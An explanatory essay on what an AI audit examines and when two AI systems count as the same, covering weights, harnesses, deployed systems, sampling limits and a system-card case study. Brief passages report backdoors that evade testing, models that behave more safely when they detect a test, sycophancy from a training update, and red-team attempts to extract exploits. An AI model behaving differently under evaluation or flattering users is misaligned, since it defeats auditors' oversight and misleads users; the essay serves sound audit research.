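# Identifying what an AI audit is about: modules, checkpoints and deployed systems, by structure or by behaviour

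## The units an audit can examine and the ways two of them can be the same

In an AI audit, a qualified party systematically examines an AI system, or the company behind it, to check whether claims about it are accurate or whether it meets a given standard. The findings are claims about, for example, how often a system refuses dangerous requests, whether it favours one group of job applicants over another, or whether it can write working malware. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers that would also cover a company's computing hardware and decision-making. Whatever the audit's scope, each finding is about a particular object. That object is hard to identify in current AI products, because a product with one public name has many parts, and its provider can replace most of them without changing the name.

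### Weights, checkpoints, modules, harnesses and deployed systems

Most of these products rest on a neural network, a large mathematical function that turns an input such as a sentence into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the weights as the numbers that represent the strength of those connections. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve performance. After release, the weights usually stay fixed. The weights can compute only with an architecture, the exact plan of which units connect to which and what operation each layer performs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions from 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and proposes that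 "AI model" should mean the trained weights together with their architecture.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point during training or at release. Developers save many during a training run and may release only one.

A module is a part that an auditor can single out, either by its place in the structure (such as the twelfth layer) or by the job it does (such as whichever group of units responds to requests for weapon recipes). Some networks contain "experts", which are blocks of weights, and a built-in mechanism that selects which experts to use for each piece of text. Sun and colleagues count all the experts and the mechanism as a single model, because they produce one output together and no expert works alone. Each expert is therefore a module. They treat an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and attaches to a network whose own weights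 stay frozen, in the same way. The word "module" also covers parts of a larger product, such as a filter.

The harness is the software that feeds a model its inputs, tools and memory and acts on its outputs. A checkpoint without a harness is just a stored file. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, call this layer the "scaffold" in coding agents, which are AI programs that draft, test and revise software in a loop. They hypothesize that rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of changes an agent can make while the weights stay frozen. They describe an experiment to test this but have not run it.

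A deployed system is the weights together with everything else that shapes what users get: prompts, filters, tools, routing, settings, serving software and hardware. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds search sources, memory, rate limits and personalisation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters. The boundary between model and system is less clear, though European law attaches separate duties to each side. Sun and colleagues include in the system standing instructions, databases that the product searches, and the setting that controls how random the answers are. They leave open whether an AI agent's tools belong to the system at all. A filter could fall on either side, because some filters are fixed rules and others are trained networks with their own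 weights.

Companies' use of the word "model" does not help much, because providers often sell a network, its filters and its standing instructions as one package and call the package a "model". OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4. Google DeepMind's document for Gemini 3 Pro is still titled "Model Card", although it also describes product-level safety filtering.

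### An invented example: Tarn

Suppose a company runs a hosted assistant under the public name Tarn. The assistant runs on the company's own computers, and users reach it over the internet. Tarn and all the figures about it are invented. It has one checkpoint. A system prompt, which is text that the harness places before every conversation, tells the checkpoint to be polite and to decline dangerous requests. A misuse filter, here a set of fixed rules, blocks some requests before they reach the checkpoint. A router sends easy requests to a quick setting without tools and harder ones to a slow setting. Both settings use the same checkpoint, but in the slow one it reasons at length and can use two tools, a web search and a program that runs code.

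The units are nested. A module, such as the twelfth layer, is part of the checkpoint. The harness adds a prompt and tools around the checkpoint, and the deployed system includes both, along with the filter, the router and the machines they all run on. "Tarn" is an identifier, the name people use for the service. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, distinguish an identifier from its referent, the specific configuration that a request under that name reaches.

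To test the claim "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests", an auditor sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to different parts of Tarn and counts a block by the filter as a refusal.

| What the auditor queries | Refusals out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint with no system prompt | 700 |
| The checkpoint with the system prompt | 850 |
| The filter alone | 900 |
| Tarn as the public reaches it | 980 |

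The last figure is 98% because the filter stops 900 of the 1,000 requests and the checkpoint, with its system prompt, refuses 80 of the remaining 100. People could use the sentence about any row of the table, but it is true of only one. A customer of the public service can rely on the 98% refusal rate, but someone who obtained the weights and ran them without the rest of the system would see only 70%.

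The 980 refusals can also be split by setting. If the router sends half of the requests to each setting, the quick one might refuse 495 of its 500 and the slow one 485. The tools and longer reasoning could explain the gap of two percentage points, which would make it a finding about the harness, or the slow setting could just be receiving harder requests. A researcher might also find a small group of units inside the network without which the bare checkpoint refuses only 50 requests instead of 700, which is a finding about a module and has no bearing on the filter.

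### Sameness at one time and sameness over time

An auditor who wants to apply a finding about one thing to another must ask whether the two are the same. Questions of synchronic identity are about sameness at a given moment, such as whether the Tarn that serves customers in France today is the same as the one that serves customers in Brazil. Questions of diachronic identity, or persistence, are about sameness over time, such as whether today's Tarn is still the one the auditor tested last year.

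*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives a worked case for each. The diachronic case concerns a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease breaks out and mostly affects older people, so the patients no longer resemble those in the system's training data. The provider retrains the core network overnight for about a month, adds constraints against unfairness by age, and changes the module that explains decisions to staff. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians think it is substantially different and want a full re-assessment. Twelve institutions in the country hold licences for the system, which adds a synchronic question, because a change made by one hospital's engineers may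 not exist in the other eleven copies.

In the synchronic case, national authorities want to buy face-recognition systems for two airports from a single vendor. Both systems use the same open-source networks to find and classify faces, and both have passed identical tests of accuracy, robustness, safety and reliability. They differ in user interface, some workflow details and speed, and the vendor charges far more for the faster one. The vendor calls them different products, but the authorities reply that they are the same device for border control because passengers queue anyway.

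Auditors need to answer both questions to know whether evidence from one copy, such as test results or incident reports, applies elsewhere. The two questions often arise together. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who tests a system through private access before its release, then has to establish that the public version is the one tested and, later, that it still is. They also describe a customer of an outside company that hosts a well-known model under its usual name. The customer cannot tell from the name whether the company has compressed, altered or replaced the model.

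### Structural identity, functional identity and lineage

Even when the time is fixed, "the same" can mean more than one thing. Two units are structurally identical if they have the same architecture, weights and code. Two copies of Tarn's checkpoint on different servers are structurally identical if every number in one file matches the corresponding number in the other. Structural identity is a much stronger condition for the whole deployed system, because the system prompt, filter rules, router, tools, serving software and hardware must also match.

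Two systems are functionally identical if they behave the same way over a stated range of inputs, within a stated tolerance. The tolerance is how much they may differ and still count as the same for a given purpose. Suppose Tarn's owner quantizes the checkpoint, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the network needs fewer computing resources to run. The old and new checkpoints are structurally different because the stored numbers have changed. Tarn now refuses 976 of the auditor's 1,000 requests, down from 980. The two versions are functionally identical over those requests if the tolerance on the refusal rate is one percentage point, but not if it is zero. Neither result covers requests in a language the auditor never tried. The auditor also has to name the measure, because two systems with the same refusal rate can refuse different requests.

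Lineage is the history of training and modification that links one checkpoint to another. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) sets out the main ways in which one checkpoint descends from others:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing checkpoint on a smaller, more specialised set of data. It either changes the weights directly or produces an adapter, which software must load onto the exact checkpoint that the developer trained it with; on any other version the behaviour is undefined.
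- Distillation trains a smaller "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student depends on the teacher and on the data that carried the imitation.
- Merging combines the weights of several trained checkpoints, for instance by a weighted average, without any new training. A merged checkpoint therefore has several parents.

A checkpoint can descend from another without resembling it. If a developer fine-tuned Tarn's checkpoint until it refused almost nothing, the result would still descend from Tarn's checkpoint.

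Door keys show how one of the three relations can hold without another. Two keys may have the same cut. A master key with a different cut may open the same door, and a locksmith may copy a key and then file the copy down until it opens nothing.

Glukhov (2026), in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, draws nearly the same distinction between structure, function and training process. He holds that people choose the standard of sameness and should say which one they chose. Any of the three standards can be used to answer either question about time. If quantization is the only change to Tarn since last year, today's checkpoint is the same as last year's by lineage but different by structure. Today's Tarn is the same as last year's by function, to within one percentage point on 1,000 harmful requests.

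### What goes wrong when nobody states the unit

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a partial or simplified unit as if it were enough to judge the whole. This could happen with Tarn in several ways. The company might supply a business partner with a version that lacks the filter. A report of 98% for the public service would then be correct, but the figure for the partner's users would be closer to 85%. An engineer might delete some of the filter's rules a week after the audit, which would make the finding out of date even though the checkpoint hadn't changed. Parts that look safe in separate tests can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a checkpoint that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may still contribute to harm once a harness lets it chain many tool calls. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk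 from a worrying checkpoint low. If a thief copies the weights, the public service's filter offers no protection against the copy.

Who is blamed can also depend on which unit is examined. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers argued that the model was inherently able to write sexual content and that their app only exposed this ability. The court looked instead at the system prompts, safety settings and conversation design, all of which the developers controlled. The developers have appealed.

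Ristea and Mavroudis split any claim that a hosted system has some property into two assertions: that a particular configuration had the property when someone evaluated it, and that later users of the same name are served that configuration. The second can be false even if the first is true. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the change to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, and reversed it within four days. Because the name stayed the same, users could not tell which version they were talking to, and researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their results still held. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, xAI's assistant, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a coalition of American state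 attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as the remedy.

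## Why neither structure nor behaviour settles identity alone

An investigator with two versions of Grok could compare their weights or their answers to the same requests. Glukhov argues that neither comparison can settle by itself whether the two are the same system. He starts from ordinary engineering practice, in which teams give a trained network a name and version number, retrain it when its accuracy drops, and treat the result as an updated version of the same system. He does not want them to stop, but he complains that people rarely state the standard of sameness the practice depends on.

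### One function, many sets of weights

In Glukhov's view, it is fairly easy to identify a system by its architecture, because engineers write the architecture down and can detect any change to it. Weights are harder to use for this, because many different sets of weights compute the same function.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens. It takes one number, x, and passes it to two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its incoming weight and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero. The network multiplies each unit's result by its outgoing weight and adds the two products.

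| | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit B | 1 | −2 | −4 |

If x is 3, unit A gives 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 and unit B gives 1 × 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is 2 × 10 − 4 × 1 = 16.

Suppose an engineer swaps the units, so that the file lists B's numbers before A's. The output is still 16, and it stays the same for every other x, because the order of two terms does not affect their sum. The engineer could also multiply unit A's incoming weight and bias by 10, to 30 and 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10, to 0.2. For x = 3, unit A now gives 100, which contributes 0.2 × 100 = 20, as before. For x = −1, the sum inside unit A changes from −2 to −20, and ReLU turns both into zero. Any positive factor would work, but a negative one would switch the unit on where it used to be off.

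Engineers often compare files by their hash, a short string computed from all the bytes in a file. Swapping the units or rescaling one of them changes the hash, although the function stays the same apart from rounding errors.

The number of equivalent files grows quickly with the number of units and layers. A layer of n units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), which is 2 for two units, 3,628,800 for ten, and a 158-digit number for a hundred. Each layer can be reordered independently, so two hidden layers of ten units have about 13 trillion combinations. Rescaling adds infinitely many more, since the scaling factor can be any positive number.

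Glukhov lists further redundancies in modern networks. Many networks represent words or images as vectors (lists of numbers) and compare two vectors by their dot product, which measures how far they point the same way. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. Layer normalisation, which resets the scale and average of the values in a layer, makes whole families of internal states equivalent.

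### How far the redundancy goes

If reordering and rescaling units were the only ways to change a network's weights without changing its function, an auditor could undo both and compare what was left. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proves that these are the only ways for some networks. The theorem covers architectures with a single output, at least two units in each earlier layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. For every such architecture, the paper constructs a network such that any other network of the same architecture that computes the same function over a bounded open region of inputs is a reordered and rescaled copy of it. The theorem excludes degenerate networks, such as those in which two units exactly cancel out, but almost all networks are non-degenerate.

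The proof relies on folds, the places where the flat pieces of a ReLU network's graph meet. A fold appears where a unit switches on or off. The two-unit example has folds at x = −1/3, where unit A switches on, and at x = 2, where unit B does. In a deeper network, the folds from later layers bend where they cross those from earlier layers. The constructed network has enough of these crossings to work out which layer each fold comes from and then, layer by layer, what the weights are.

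The theorem guarantees only that at least one such network exists for each architecture, and a company's trained network may not be like it. Phuong and Lampert suggest that typical networks may be harder to identify, and point out that even if few sets of weights give exactly the same function, many more may give nearly the same one. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) instead gives conditions under which any two networks that compute the same function must be reordered and rescaled copies of each other.

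*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units. Each has a whole region of weight settings, not just isolated points, in which the function determines the weights up to the order and scale of the hidden units. The number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the function is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because rescaling a hidden unit has no effect on the function. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases, so it has at most seven such ways.

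Grillo and Montúfar also found regions where the weights can vary continuously without affecting the function, in ways that are neither reordering nor rescaling, even though the networks have no superfluous units. An auditor who corrected for reordering and rescaling could therefore still be left with two different files for one function. Researchers have only started to classify the redundancies of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

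### Tests can refute sameness but cannot establish it

Glukhov argues that behaviour alone cannot settle identity. A single input on which two networks give different outputs proves that they compute different functions, but no finite number of matching outputs proves that they compute the same one. He supports this with the universal approximation theorem, which holds that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Whatever inputs an auditor has tried, some other network can match the audited one on all of them and differ on others.

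Adding three hidden units alters the two-unit network in this way. They switch on at x = 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, with incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights of 1,000, −2,000 and 1,000. Together they add a narrow spike between 1.4 and 1.6 and cancel out everywhere else. At x = 1.5 the original network gives 11 and the altered one gives 111. An auditor who tried every whole number from minus one million to one million would find no difference between the two networks.

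The auditor in this example could find the spike by trying more numbers, but some hidden behaviour can't be found that way. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of querying will uncover.

A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test. Engineers trust it because they can read the code and reason about all the inputs at once, which they cannot yet do for a large network. The contrast between trained networks and ordinary software is therefore weaker than Glukhov makes it when he says that ordinary software follows a specification and that engineers can, at least in principle, test it in full.

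### What 3,000 matching answers prove

Tests that cannot prove two systems are the same can still put an upper limit on how often they differ. Suppose Tarn's owner releases an update. An auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from a month of user requests and sends each one to the old and new versions, with randomness turned off. For every prompt, the two versions either both refuse or both comply.

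If the versions disagree on a fraction e of such requests, the chance that m random prompts all miss the disagreement is (1 − e)^m. With e = 0.001 and m = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. An auditor who finds no disagreement in 3,000 prompts can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 0.1%, meaning that a higher rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that an auditor needs about ln(1/h)/e prompts to keep the chance of missing a behaviour down to h, where ln is the natural logarithm. For h = 0.05, ln(1/h) is about 3, so the auditor needs about 3,000 prompts for a rate of 0.1% and 3 million for a rate of one in a million.

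A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 disagreements in every million requests, and the test will usually miss rarer ones.

| True disagreement rate | Disagreements per million requests | Chance that 3,000 prompts show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 97% |

The bound also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the sample. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on almost every trip. Suppose the update may have broken Tarn's answers in one regional language. Requests in that language make up 1 in 20,000 of the auditor's prompts but half of the traffic in a new market, so the failure rate there is 50% if the update broke those answers and 0 if it didn't. The auditor has an 86% chance of drawing none of these requests. If the two possibilities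 are equally likely, Srivastava's bound implies that any estimate of the failure rate in the new market will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average.

An auditor who suspected the language could add prompts in it. The difficulty is greatest when nobody knows which inputs matter. If those inputs follow no pattern and make up 1 in 20,000 of all inputs, 3,000 prompts have at most a 15% chance of hitting one, even if the auditor chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. Srivastava also cites evidence that some models can tell a test from real use and behave more safely in the test, so test results would make these models look safer than they are in real use.

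### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

Developers often rely on matching scores, which are weaker evidence than matching answers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks with equal scores can still differ substantially. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data.

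In one experiment, researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same photographs 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On average, any two of the networks gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. A larger classifier with more prior training did better, but separately trained versions of it still disagreed on 6% of the ordinary photographs and 25% of those in ObjectNet.

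D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models had the same architecture, data and training method, and did about equally well at the task. But the correlation between how strongly a model associated jobs with women and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. An auditor's finding about gender bias in one of these models would therefore not carry over to another.

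These models are old and small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. But an average score does not show which cases a system gets wrong, whatever the system's size.

### Glukhov's conditions for a claim of sameness

Glukhov sets a condition for each basis on which people can claim that two trained systems are the same.

Anyone making a claim about behaviour must specify which inputs and outputs it covers and how much difference it allows. For Tarn, the claim could cover English requests of under 500 words and allow refusal rates to differ by up to one percentage point. Without such limits, he writes, similar performance shows only that both systems are adequate for the task.

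A claim about structure needs a "gauge fix", a term from physics for a rule that picks one description out of many equivalent ones. For the two-unit network, the rule could be to rescale each unit until its incoming weight is 1 and then list the units in order of bias. Unit A becomes (1, 1/3, 6) and unit B stays at (1, −2, −4), with B listed first. The original, swapped and rescaled files all become the same file. Glukhov does not require the rule to give a unique result in every case, and this rule would not remove the extra redundancy that Grillo and Montúfar found. He asks developers to document the rule with the model, so that others know which differences it ignores.

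For a claim based on training, the developer must state when two training runs count as producing the same system, and how it will detect and justify any departure from the procedure. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, 50 image classifiers differed only in their random seed, but some handled pixelated photographs much better than others. Criteria that leave out the seed would count all 50 as one system.

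### The opposing views he answers

Many engineers consider two systems the same for all practical purposes if their outputs match within acceptable limits. Glukhov agrees that this is workable and lets teams replace parts easily. But he objects that someone could modify a system so that it passes every test and still does something new, and possibly hostile, on one particular input. This counts against any claim that two systems are the same on all inputs. It is a much weaker objection to an auditor's claim that two versions of Tarn disagree on fewer than 0.1% of requests like last month's, because that limited claim already meets Glukhov's condition on regions and tolerances.

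Some people identify a model with its weights and internal organisation, which can be stored, copied and inspected. One objection is that many sets of weights can implement the same function and none of them is privileged, so inspection cannot recover a unique object.

The remaining view is that nobody needs to define a trained system's identity if the developer controls the process that produces it, through documented training, set evaluations and audit trails. Glukhov accepts that this works in practice and that institutions increasingly rely on it. He thinks the problem remains, however, because people still have to decide when two runs have produced the same system and whether a change is an update or a replacement. His objection seems right, but it shows only that the developer needs to write down its criteria for these decisions, which a careful developer may already have done.

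### What identical files settle

Glukhov's argument against structure does not rule out inferring identical behaviour from identical structure. Two deployed systems with the same weights, code and settings behave the same way when they receive identical inputs, apart from numerical noise and any deliberate randomness in how they choose words. The inputs have to include everything that reaches the network, such as the system prompt and search results. Tarn's checkpoint, for example, refused more requests with its system prompt than without it. Systems with different structures can also behave the same way, so identical behaviour does not establish identical structure.

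Redundancies in a model's structure allow different files to produce the same behaviour, so matching structure is not necessary for matching behaviour. They never make identical files behave differently. An auditor usually wants to know whether last year's finding still applies, and it does if every part of the system and its inputs match. If the file hashes differ, the auditor has learned little, because the cause could be anything from a reordering of units to a complete replacement. The likely mistake is an unnecessary re-test, which is usually less serious than missing a real change.

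This weakens Glukhov's claim that structure cannot ground identity, but does not refute it. A complete criterion would also have to determine when two different files hold the same system, which comparing hashes cannot do. He could add that requiring identical files is itself a choice of standard, and the strictest one. But people have good reason to choose it, because it provides a guarantee over all inputs that no amount of testing can.

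Access to the weights can sometimes establish that two networks behave the same even when their files differ. In Glukhov's examples, simple algebra proves that swapping two units leaves the output unchanged for every input. In less obvious cases, formal verification software can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verifiers usually search for a counterexample and prove the property if they can show that none exists. For a comparison of two networks, the property would be that their outputs always differ by less than a set tolerance.

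Such proofs are hard to scale. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two ReLU networks equal within a tolerance is coNP-complete. A counterexample is therefore quick to check once found, but no known method can quickly rule one out for every pair of networks, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Sameness is thus harder to establish than to refute even for an auditor who has the weights, though the asymmetry is milder than for one who doesn't.

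Exact equality is easier to decide for networks with one hidden layer. Two networks are equal if the difference between their outputs is zero for every input, and when both have one hidden layer, that difference is itself a network with one hidden layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that a program can efficiently decide whether the graph of such a network is a single flat piece. If it is, the program can then check whether its value is zero. The paper also shows that deciding flatness is intractable in general for networks with two or more hidden layers. Current language models have many layers and billions of weights, so these results give no practical way to prove that two of them are equal.

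The guarantee from identical files does not extend to nearly identical ones. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, notes that small structural changes can cause large differences in function. If an update alters even a few weights, the auditor has to test behaviour again, with the limits of testing with 3,000 prompts. If the files match exactly, the auditor can reuse only what the first audit found. The copy will also have any behaviour that audit missed, such as one that appears once in 100,000 requests.

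## Choosing the unit and the test of sameness

The finding determines whether an auditor should compare file hashes, answers or something else. Suppose an audit finds that "Tarn can write working malware" and that "Tarn refuses 98% of harmful requests". If an engineer then deleted the misuse filter, only the second finding would become false. The auditor therefore has to start from the finding and work out which parts of Tarn it depends on.

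### From the claim to the unit

The auditor begins by writing down the property, the users it concerns and the conditions. An auditor can test a claim such as "Tarn, as deployed to the public in English, refuses at least 97% of these 1,000 requests", but not one as vague as "Tarn is safe". The auditor should also specify whether the claim is about what the system can do or what it usually does, since a filter or refusal training may hide an ability that the weights still have.

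The auditor then includes in the unit every part of the deployed system whose replacement could change the property. Tarn's refusal rate depends on the checkpoint, the system prompt and the filter, and perhaps on the router. For the malware claim, the unit is the checkpoint with a good harness, because tools and longer reasoning can turn a broken program into a working one. This unit excludes the filter, because a stolen copy would run without it. An auditor who is unsure about a part can change it alone and repeat the test. Choosing too narrow a unit is usually worse than choosing too wide a one, because findings can seem to hold after they have become false, whereas too wide a unit makes findings lapse after harmless changes.

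The auditor also needs to know who controls each part, because whoever controls a part can make the finding out of date by changing it, and should report those changes. Tarn's owner controls the checkpoint and the filter, but a business customer might write its own system prompt, and the web search returns pages that neither of them wrote. The auditor could test several typical customer prompts, or restrict the finding to the owner's prompt.

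An auditor's access limits which tests of sameness they can use. An auditor who has the files can compare hashes, while one who can only send requests has to compare behaviour within a tolerance. Training records establish a checkpoint's lineage, which suggests what problems it may have inherited but does not show that an old finding still holds. An auditor who cannot examine the whole unit has to make a narrower claim. For example, someone who can only use the public version of Tarn can report how often it refuses, but not that its weights lack a dangerous ability, because the filter may have blocked the requests that would have revealed it.

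These questions lead to different units for five common types of claim.

| Type of claim | Unit | Test of sameness | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The weights, with safeguards off and the best harness available | Identical weights; a new test after any retraining or a large improvement in harnesses | Access without filters, a version that does not refuse, expert testers |
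| Refusal behaviour | The deployed system as a stated group of users reaches it | Identical weights, prompts, filters and routing, or refusal rates within a stated tolerance on the same requests | Tests through the users' own route, records of versions and settings |
| Bias in one use | The deployed system with the customer's settings and the people it is used on | Same use and population, and differences between groups within a stated tolerance | Real or realistic cases, results by group, the customer's prompt and procedures |
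| Legal compliance | The system as the law defines it, with its declared purpose | The law's own test if it has one; otherwise the same purpose, requirements and measured performance | Technical documentation, change logs, monitoring records |
| Company safety practice | The company, including models it uses only internally | Same policies, controls and responsibilities still in force | Internal records, staff interviews, inspection of security and hardware |

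### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic released a single set of weights as two products. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on pre-release tests, describes both. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

A finding that depends only on the weights carries over from one to the other. For the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm. It inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This is reasonable for conversations handled entirely by the shared weights, but a safeguard can send a request to a different model. Anthropic later described one of Fable 5's safeguards as doing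 this, and removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version of that safeguard.

The cybersecurity results for Mythos 5.1 do not carry over to Fable 5.1. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, in 245 of 250 attempts on a version of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 5, another recent model, succeeded in 131. When someone asks Fable 5.1 for an exploit, a probe uses the network's internal activity to flag the request, and a separate model decides whether to block it. If the request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. These safeguards were triggered consistently across all the cyber tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and reports no separate scores for it. The Mythos result is still relevant to the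 risk that someone steals the weights or gets around the safeguards.

Evidence about the safeguards doesn't transfer in the other direction either. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits from Fable 5.1, but obtained no complete working exploit from Fable alone. That result provides no assurance about Mythos 5.1 with its cyber safeguards relaxed.

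Even the ranking of two models on refusals can depend on the unit. Anthropic measured how often a model's response to a harmful request gave no help with the harm. It tested each model through its developer API without a system prompt and on its consumer site, claude.ai, with one.

| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 through the API without a system prompt, but better on claude.ai. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14 percentage points) through the API and 94% of the time (±7 points) on claude.ai. Anthropic ran these tests without the real-time probes and monitoring that it adds in production, so neither setup exactly matches what the public uses.

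The product names do not reliably identify the setup. Anthropic says in one passage that Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and in another that it has none. In the chapter on harmful requests, "Mythos 5.1" is supposed to refer to the API without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" to the consumer site, but the tables list the results for both under "Claude Fable 5.1".

Some of the biology findings concern different weights from those of the released model. Refusals would have lowered the scores on several tests, so Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the usual training against harmful answers. That makes sense for a capability claim, since refusals hide what a model can do. But applying those scores to the released model relies on shared lineage and Anthropic's judgement that the snapshot was representative, because comparing hashes would show only that the files differ.

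### Identity by purpose: the function+ account

In 2009, the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas proposed function+, an account of artefacts that puts purpose ahead of make-up. They hold that we can compare artefacts only if their designers made them for the same job. Two such artefacts can be the same even if their materials differ, provided their parts work together on the same principle and in the same standard arrangement. A stricter view requires them to consist of the same parts. The "+" stands for the social setting, with its norms and expectations about what counts as working properly.

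Ferrario adapted the account to AI systems in 2025 and applied it to European law in 2026. His version has three elements:

- The intended function is what the system is designed to do, such as sorting emergency patients by priority.
- The trustworthiness profile is the set of requirements the system must meet to count as working properly in its context. They may cover accuracy, robustness, fairness and explanations, and a document for each sets out how and how far the system will meet it.
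- The trustworthiness level is a summary of how well the system meets the profile at a given time.

A system persists from one time to another if all three are the same at both times. Two systems are the same at a given time if they match on all three. Neither definition includes the weights, so a provider could replace the whole network and still have the same system. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but would probably count as different systems, because Anthropic intends them for different users and holds them to different safeguards.

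In the hospital case, Ferrario concludes that the triage system does not persist unless the provider had planned the changes in its original documents and the level held steady. European law's test of "substantial modification" similarly exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. The profile changed because of the new fairness constraints and the new explanations, which tell patients what would have had to be different for them to get high priority. Ferrario also takes the month of retraining as a likely sign that the level had fallen, which is less convincing because the accuracy stayed stable in his description. The change of profile is enough to support the clinicians who wanted a new assessment.

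In the border-control case, whether the two face-recognition systems are the same depends on whether the profile includes speed. If the profile covers only the tests that both systems passed, they are the same, and the authorities need not pay more for the faster one. The vendor's own index of "system operational adequacy" includes speed and is higher for the expensive system. If the profile includes that index, the systems' levels differ and they are not the same. Function+ shows what the two sides disagree about, but someone still has to decide which measures the profile should include.

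### The checklist D1 to D3

Ferrario turns the test for two systems into three decisions for auditors, buyers and regulators.

Under D1, the auditor checks whether the intended purposes match by comparing the declared purpose, the conditions of use, the people the system is meant for and the uses the provider excludes. The auditor also compares assumptions about the surroundings, such as the cameras, the speed required and the staff who supervise the system. The border systems pass if both sets of documents describe the same checks on queueing passengers. If one system is described as producing results for people who walk past without stopping, speed becomes part of the purpose and the comparison may end here.

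Under D2, the auditor checks whether the profiles match. Two vendors may both promise "fairness" but measure it differently, so the auditor has to compare the metrics, test data and pass marks as well as the headings. The auditor also checks the rule that combines the separate scores into one level, including the weight given to each score.

At D3, the auditor compares the current levels, using monitoring records, incident histories and version identifiers. Both providers must still use the combining rule they declared at D2. Two systems that matched at purchase can fail D3 a year later if one has deteriorated.

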